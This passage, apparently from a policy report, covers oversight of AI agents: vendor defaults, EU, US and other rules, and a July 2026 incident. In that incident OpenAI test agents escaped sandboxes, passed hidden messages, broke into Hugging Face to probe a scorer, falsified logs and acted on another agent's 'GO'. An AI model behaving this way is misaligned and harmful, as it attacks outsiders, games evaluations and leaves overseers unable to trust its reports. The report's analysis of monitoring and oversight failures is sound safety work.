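The Index also rates each agent's autonomy, with higher levels meaning less human involvement. Browser agents scored 4 or 5 and gave users little opportunity to intervene during a task. Business platforms, such as Microsoft's Copilot agents and Google's Gemini Enterprise, scored 1 or 2 while a customer was building an agent but often 3 to 5 once the agent was in use, because events such as an incoming email could start it with nobody present. A customer who watches every step while building an agent may therefore have much less oversight of it once it is running.

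On the large cloud platforms, customers also have to add some of the oversight themselves. Amazon's AgentCore isolates each session, as the section on containers described, but Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026), a community post, shows developers how to build their own check on an agent's actions. The developer sends each proposed action to a small model, which estimates how likely the action is to be harmful or the result of prompt injection. The developer's code then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Developers who don't read such advice may never build the check.

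The Index's data stop at December 2025, before Dots, Muse and Claude Code's new default, and it covers only what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only 23% responded, and just four sent substantive comments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have since published much more about their agents, but these pages mostly describe the companies' own products, and they concentrate on isolation and review.

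### How the laboratories oversee their own agents

AI companies' own staff don't always have the same settings as customers. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires its employees to keep Codex in the sandbox, limits which internet addresses it can reach and turns on Auto-review. Employees cannot switch to full access. Customers can, so isolation is only a default when they run Codex on their own computers.

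Anthropic made auto mode the default for its staff too. The classifier once stopped Claude from shutting down programs in roughly 2,000 Kubernetes pods and from making deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors.

Models still in development need different oversight because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out, they may not have finished their safety training. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, describes how OpenAI monitors its own training runs and agents. Outside testers had found gaps in that monitoring. In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms). OpenAI chose to invite them, and customers' settings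 don't affect any of this work.

### The stage each part has reached

The table uses the four stages from the first section and covers customers only.

| Part of oversight | Stage in late 2026 | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | On by default in Codex; personal agents start with only the apps the user connects | Users can give Codex full access, and a connected account may hold far more than the task needs |
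| Isolation | Effectively required in Muse, Dots and Codex's cloud version; on by default in Codex on a user's own computer | Optional in Claude Code |
| Human approval | On by default in Codex for actions outside the sandbox, and in Muse and Dots for purchases | Optional in interactive Claude Code sessions since August 2026, though recommended for high-stakes changes |
| Activity logs | Available in Muse; partial in Codex | Public descriptions give few details |
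| Automated monitoring | On by default in Claude Code, Muse and Dots | Optional in Codex, and for developers to add on some cloud platforms |
| Means to stop | Available, mostly as automatic brakes in coding agents | Limited in many browser agents |

The companies that make the agents set all of these defaults and can change them quickly. Anthropic announced its new default for Claude Code on 7 August 2026 and began switching customers to it a week later, whereas Microsoft and Google took years to move their customers to two-step login.

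## What do laws, standards and supervisors require of AI agents today?

No law required human approval or automated review, so Anthropic was free to replace one with the other within weeks. Its customers have much the same freedom. As of early December 2026, an ordinary company generally breaks no rule written for AI by leaving an office or coding agent unsupervised. The European Union has passed rules on logs and human oversight, but they will cover only certain uses and will not apply before December 2027. Most other official documents on agents are advice.

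Suppose a company that sells office furniture uses one AI agent to read and answer its email and another to change its website's code. Nobody approves what the agents do, watches them or reads their logs. The table shows whether the company would break each set of rules.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Status in early December 2026 | Is the furniture company breaking them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: staff training | Organisations that make AI systems or use them at work | In force | Not by leaving the agents unsupervised, but it must take steps to train staff |
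| EU AI Act: logs and human oversight | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data | In force | Possibly, if the agents' access to customer data is insecure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models | Applies from January 2027 | No |
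| US standards work on agents | Anyone who chooses to use it | Voluntary | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Anyone who chooses to use it | Voluntary | No |
| China's measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public | In force | No, if the agents are only for internal work |
| Global guidance for financial firms | Banks, insurers and similar firms | Advice | No |

Data protection law is the most likely to cause the company trouble. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate security for personal data, whatever tool handles it. If the email agent can open every customer record and nobody limits or monitors it, a regulator might decide that the security is inadequate. But the regulator would have to judge each case, because the law contains no list of controls for agents.

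The same regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Unless an exception applies, an agent that refuses loans without human involvement could break this rule, while one that answers questions about desk deliveries would not.

### What the EU AI Act says about oversight

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on *providers*, the companies that make AI systems, and on *deployers*, the organisations that use them at work. Providers based elsewhere must comply if they sell in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, three articles matter most to the oversight of agents:

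- *Article 12* requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and check how it is working.
- *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar.
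- *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

Articles 12 and 14 mainly cover what the product can do, while Article 26 addresses whether anyone uses those features. Without Article 26, a company could buy an agent with a stop button but make no one responsible for using it.

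The three articles cover logs, monitoring and stop controls, but do not generally require a person to approve each action. Article 14 makes the amount of oversight depend on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, and in most cases requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. None of the three mentions a sandbox or least privilege, although Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks.

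McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that the Act asks for an overseer with competence, training and authority, but nobody has explained who that person is or how to enforce the requirement. She is right that the wording leaves a lot open. A company could appoint an overworked manager who has the authority to stop the agent but no time to watch it. She overstates the enforcement problem, since the Act provides for national authorities and fines, though many of those authorities are not ready.

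### Which agents are high-risk?

Under the Act, an agent's risk class depends on what people use it for and very little on how much it can do by itself. A simple program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while a coding agent that could delete a company's entire database normally is not.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is by being used in a field listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds credit assessment and law enforcement. A system in one of these fields can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

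Second, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an independent safety assessment. The amendments of July 2026 narrowed this category. A component now counts as having a safety function only if its maker intended it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A component meant solely for convenience, automation or helping the user has no safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

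The furniture company's two agents fall into neither category. That could change if the manager told the email agent to read job applications and rank the candidates. That is high-risk work, and because the company had changed the agent's purpose, it could legally become the agent's provider, with much heavier duties. A single instruction can therefore move the same software into the high-risk class, and the person who gives it may not know that the class exists.

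### How the EU postponed its deadline

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products.

According to the regulation, the deadline was moved mainly because the technical standards for compliance and the national enforcement authorities were late, and because keeping the original date would have risked much higher costs for companies. The American zero trust programme could start from NIST's definition, but the EU set its deadline before the standards were ready and then had to postpone it by 16 months for the uses in Annex III.

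Some systems will be exempt from the duties even after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This rule is easy to apply to a factory machine, but agents change all the time. A provider might replace the underlying AI model, add a tool or remove an approval step in an ordinary update, and it is open to argument which of these changes are significant.

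The amendments also changed who supervises many agents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will generally supervise systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. This appears to include Codex, Claude Code, Muse and Dots. National authorities will still supervise most of the companies that use them. The AI Office is therefore a possible control point, because it could ask for a change to a product that many companies use. But it can demand logs and human oversight only if the product is high-risk, and an ordinary coding agent is not.

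Some duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers and deployers must also take steps to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge they need to use AI sensibly. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since the July amendments they need not guarantee any particular level. The furniture company could probably comply with the literacy duty by giving its staff suitable training, even if it then left both agents running unwatched.

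### What NIST is working on

In the United States, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It is meant to encourage industry to develop standards for agents, to support open protocols that connect agents to other software, and to promote research into agent security. NIST does not regulate companies, so nobody has to follow the results unless a law, an order or a contract requires it.

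In the same month NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how an organisation should identify its agents and control their access. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose to adapt standards that companies already use for people and programs. At the furniture company, the standards could fit together like this:

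1. The company gives the email agent an identity of its own instead of letting it use an employee's. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across different systems, can create the identity and later cancel it everywhere.
2. The agent proves that it is the program it appears to be. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, gives it a cryptographic identity for this purpose.
3. An employee signs in with OpenID Connect, a common login standard, and asks the agent to rearrange a meeting.
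4. OAuth, a standard for passing on limited access, issues the agent a token. The token might let it change this employee's calendar but not read the payroll.
5. The calendar checks the token before making the change, and the log records both the agent and the employee it was acting for.

The separate identity matters because an agent using an employee's account has all of that employee's permissions, and the log can't show which of them took an action. Separate identities would also make it easier to cut off an agent without locking out the employee.

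These standards can transmit a decision about access, but somebody still has to make it. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent if nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They ask what should happen when an agent combines several harmless pieces of information into something the user is not allowed to see. An ordinary access system would miss this because it checks each document separately. They also ask how to keep logs that nobody can alter and how to tie an approval to the person who gave it.

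The paper covers only agents inside an organisation, because the organisation has less control over agents from outside, such as a customer's shopping agent that contacts the furniture company. The public could comment until 2 April 2026. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products, like the one NIST produced for zero trust. A separate part of NIST had already asked for information on securing agents to help it write guidelines.

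Voluntary work like this can matter later, as NIST's zero trust document did once an executive order drew on it. Nothing comparable has happened with the work on agent identity. The bills before Congress, covered in the next section, are not law.

### State laws cover the developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

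The law does deal with agents in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covers a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. The large developers' plans must cover models they use internally. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an agent that wiped a furniture company's order book would fall far below the threshold.

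The law lets the developer decide the details of the plan. If a large developer's plan says that it monitors its internal agents and it fails to do so, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. The scheme is somewhat like the federal form for software suppliers, though a published plan at least lets outsiders see what the company has promised.

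New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires the developer's customers to supervise the agents they use or sets product defaults, such as requiring approval before a deletion.

### Singapore's framework and China's measures

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can use, name the people responsible for it, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends testing agents before use, monitoring them afterwards, and checking that human reviewers are still paying attention. Although the framework is voluntary, it covers more of the six parts of oversight than the EU's three articles do, and it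 applies to ordinary office agents as well as those that screen job applicants.

China's binding measures on generative AI have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They make the provider responsible for matters such as illegal content and the protection of users' data. They exclude organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, so a Chinese furniture company could run a coding agent internally without coming under them. The measures might apply to an agent that chats with the company's customers, because that is closer to a public service.

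### Banks have guidance, and supervisors who can use it

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has issued the most specific international advice on when an agent should stop and ask a person. It published a draft in June 2026 and a final version on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final version advises financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

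The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the June draft gave transactions above a set threshold as an example of a trigger. A bank might let an agent make small refunds by itself but require an employee to approve large ones. Amounts are easy to check, but a money threshold would not have stopped Muse from giving out Matt Robb's home address.

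The final version also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This affects the design of controls, because a manager who tells an employee to clear a backlog of complaints can usually assume that the employee won't delete them, but can't safely assume the same of an agent.

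DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts an FSB case study that shows why a firm might want limits of this kind. Testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files during the tests. The account does not show how often such attempts succeed at firms that skip these tests.

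Human approval is only part of the draft advice from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The limits of human review at large scale shaped the recommendations, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that keeping overall accountability was more important than relying on a person to check each decision.

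None of this is binding. The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes its 12 practices as a "menu" for firms to adapt to their size and to the risks of each use. The final version is also voluntary. National supervisors have taken a similar approach. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in October (*AI in financial services*, 2026). Dubai's regulator, the DFSA, states explicitly that the safeguards in its research paper, *Frontier and agentic AI*, do not create supervisory requirements or indicate future ones.

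Even so, a bank differs from a furniture company because it already has a general duty to manage its risks and a supervisor who can punish it for failing. The OCC fined Capital One for managing its cloud risks badly, without needing a rule about how many storage buckets a firewall could read. A supervisor could make the same case against a bank that let an agent move customers' money with nobody watching. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written about the draft practices, expects them to influence supervisors. If it is right, a bank that ignores them will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

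## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face breach change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Within weeks, OpenAI required monitoring and stronger isolation in much of its research. By early December, Congress had still passed none of the leading bills on advanced AI, though the White House had a voluntary agreement with six companies.

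### From a test to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it left out some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found flaws in that service and used them to get out of the sandboxes. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part.

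OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

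Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR found that the agents could already work out the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

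Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of its code and took passwords and keys, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data, with no sign that anyone had altered its public models. The company was then still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. The agents also used several accounts on other services, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

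Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Safety filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial AI models, but the filters that customers get by default blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had turned off similar filters for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident, but it did not conclude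 that default filters are a mistake.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The unusual behaviour had begun two months before the breach, and people at OpenAI saw parts of it.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alarms did not know how significant this was |
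| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the software service, and responders found signs that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and fixed known flaws; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
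| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The alarm on 27 June is the most telling, because the responders correctly identified the test that caused it and let the test continue. Their decision is easier to understand because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alarm can look like a sign that the test is working.

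### Monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had a system that might have helped. It used AI models to look for signs of trouble in other models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons about what to do next. Before the breach, these monitors covered most of its employees' use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the ExploitGym tests.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company, possibly without authorisation. But OpenAI had expanded the system since July, and by August the company knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff on duty on 27 June did not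 act on one.

The test also lacked the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later repeated it with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran records of the incident through Auto-review, the model that checks Codex's riskier requests, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tried. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI sells the products it was testing. If the results are roughly right, an ordinary customer's coding agent had better safeguards than a more capable model that OpenAI was running internally.

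OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, since a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test and reveal little about its abilities. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only observes the agent, which doesn't limit what the agent can do.

The computing power that monitoring requires may partly explain the gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company says only that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Amazon's block on public storage long had a similar gap, because it came on automatically only for buckets that people created by hand. In both cases, whether the existing protection applied depended on how somebody had started the work.

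### What OpenAI made compulsory for itself

OpenAI announced its new rules on 18 and 26 August, though some had taken effect earlier:

- *Monitoring* is compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. For Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing for release, it is compulsory for all use with tools.
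- *Isolation* is stricter for code that a model has written. On 20 July OpenAI required all work in the affected research environment to run in micro-virtual machines, the kind of isolation that Amazon already gave its customers' agents. High-risk work must also have two separate layers of network restrictions, so that one failure does not open a route to the internet.
- *Severe alerts* summon staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

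The 30-minute rule may be the most important of these because it makes doubt a reason to stop a test, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a clear need to stop it. The rule works in the same way as Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. It still depends on people, but OpenAI says it is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and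 its own policy called for a pause in that case. The breach was therefore only one of two causes of the pause, but it clearly prompted the isolation rule of 20 July, since OpenAI introduced the rule on the day it linked its agents to the breach.

The new rules do not require a person to approve each action, which would be unworkable with thousands of agents running at once. The breach also exposed a weakness in how agents handle permission. One agent recognised that it should not attack a real company and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, though no person had given approval. NIST had asked in its February concept paper how to tie an approval to the person who gave it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which makes such mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

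Activity logs turned out to be less reliable than they had seemed. The agents looked for ways to falsify their records because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but METR's finding supports Saltzer and Schroeder's old doubts about relying on records.

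OpenAI's researchers must now follow these rules, but they are voluntary for the company, which can relax them. Relaxing them would be harder if OpenAI included them in the plan that California's SB 53 requires it to follow. The rules also don't cover other companies' research or the agents that customers run.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. The bill would set up a framework for testing advanced models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose original text is dated 22 July, proposes federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy such models. Bills like these take time to draft, so the breach probably brought them attention more than it inspired them.

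The names of two other bills reflect the fear of runaway agents more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, was about the ability to shut AI systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September, would make NIST's otherwise voluntary standards for agents binding on federal contractors, including many companies that only use AI. NIST has to finish the standards first. The furniture company in the previous section would presumably be affected only if it were a federal contractor.

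By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three proposals as the serious contenders. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

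| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main duty on developers | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before releasing a model | Meeting government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it |
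| Liability for what agents do | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others |
| Status in early December | Not law; no Republican sponsor | Not law; no Republican sponsor | Discussion draft; one Republican sponsor |

The SAFE AI Act deals with agent oversight most directly. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities. Hashim writes that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

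A rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to the July breach, because the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use, but its requirement to test models first might not have helped, because the agents escaped during a test. The Act's other provisions look more relevant. CAISI could have required closer supervision of the test, and Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI for the damage. Liability for such damage would also give developers a reason to switch on monitoring that otherwise only costs them money.

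Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Hashim considers the delay the bill's biggest problem. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will also lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but President Trump could veto them. On 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, although he also said the bad elements of AI needed careful management.

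As described, all three proposals concern the companies that develop the most advanced models. None would require a business to supervise the agents it buys, or a vendor to switch on specific protections for its customers.

### The White House's voluntary accord

The administration has preferred agreements to laws. At the end of September, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

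On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the six companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

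The accord has set deadlines, while Congress has not yet passed a law, and auditors could check whether a company's monitors are running on all the work they should cover. But the accord is nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. Hashim writes that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models, so the government's approach may be firmer in practice than Trump's remark suggests.

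### Was this the forcing event?

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Critics called it an ordinary human failure of test design, and OpenAI's own reports contain much evidence for that view. The company set tasks that may have had no solution, gave many agents the same login to a shared service, left its monitors off and let a test continue after an alarm. The security principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975 would have ruled out the shared login.

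What followed depended on the agents' abilities as well as the poor test design. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work and kept going for days without human direction. With a much weaker model, the same test would probably have ended in a low score. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, so a badly designed test may now harm outsiders.

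A second incident in the same month makes it harder to blame the breach on one company's carelessness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted. As in the Hugging Face breach, the testers had reduced the safeguards on a capable model that could reach the outside world.

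The Hugging Face breach had less political effect than SolarWinds, which reached thousands of organisations, including federal agencies, and led to an executive order within five months. The Hugging Face breach became public within days, but it did limited damage, mostly to one company, and after nearly five months it had led to no binding federal rule. There was also no finished standard for agents that an order could have adopted, as the zero trust order adopted NIST's.

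The breach led OpenAI to require monitoring for much more of its research, only some of which had been monitored before. The breach's effect on the rest of the industry is less certain. The accord and the bills came afterward, but Congress was already working on AI legislation, and concern about increasingly capable models was also growing for other reasons.

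## How is agent oversight unlike encryption, access control and isolation?

Encryption, access rules and sandboxes mostly work without further attention once somebody has set them up. Some parts of agent oversight do too, but human approval requires a person to concentrate every time an agent asks for it.

### Review time grows with the number of agents

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 5% of them need a person's approval. (In OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, the share that went outside the sandbox was about 7%.) If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each request, the daily total is:

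- 10,000 × 5% = 500 requests
- 500 × 20 seconds = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

If the company runs ten times as many agents on similar work, it needs about 28 hours of review a day, or three and a half full-time reviewers. A website, by contrast, doesn't need ten times as many certificates to serve ten times as many visitors.

Twenty seconds may also be too short. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. These times aren't directly comparable to the twenty seconds, because participants were checking a whole piece of code rather than a single command. But if even one in ten of the company's 500 requests needed ten minutes, those 50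 would take more than eight hours.

A reviewer who handles hundreds of requests also gets worse at reviewing them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. If the reviewer can handle 50 requests before tiring, the chance reaches 20% at the 90th. The company's reviewer would then catch only one in five dangerous actions in the day's remaining 410 requests.

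Turan applied the model to 125 mostly difficult actions. With the same capacity of 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 22% when only 72% of the actions were sent. Beyond a certain point, more human review made the system less safe. This result follows from an assumed curve for how reviewers become less reliable as they tire, which Turan did not measure in real people. Anthropic's experiment supports the decline, but its testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a fresh reviewer may be much less reliable than Turan assumes.

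Another AI model can do most of the reviewing, as one now does in Claude Code. This replaces human attention with computing power, which is much easier to buy. But it is hard to show that the reviewing model is reliable, because its measured performance depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reported that an earlier version missed 81% of risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Anthropic has improved the classifier since then, but ambiguity probably explains much of the gap. Turan's automated reviewer also had trouble with hard cases, and could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly all the harmless ones to a person as well.

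### Oversight takes away some of what users pay for

By the time browsers began warning about every unencrypted page, HTTPS caused visitors almost no inconvenience. An approval prompt, by contrast, interrupts work the user bought the agent to do alone. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, although the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch.

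Users who find approval prompts too disruptive turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't help because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. People report accidents more often than uneventful sessions, so these numbers don't show how often such problems occur.

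The contrast between agent oversight and the earlier measures is smaller than it first appears. Site owners once feared that encryption would slow their servers, and Docker's filter broke some programs. Engineers reduced these problems over time, and they can do the same for some kinds of oversight. A good sandbox even reduces interruptions, as it does in Codex.

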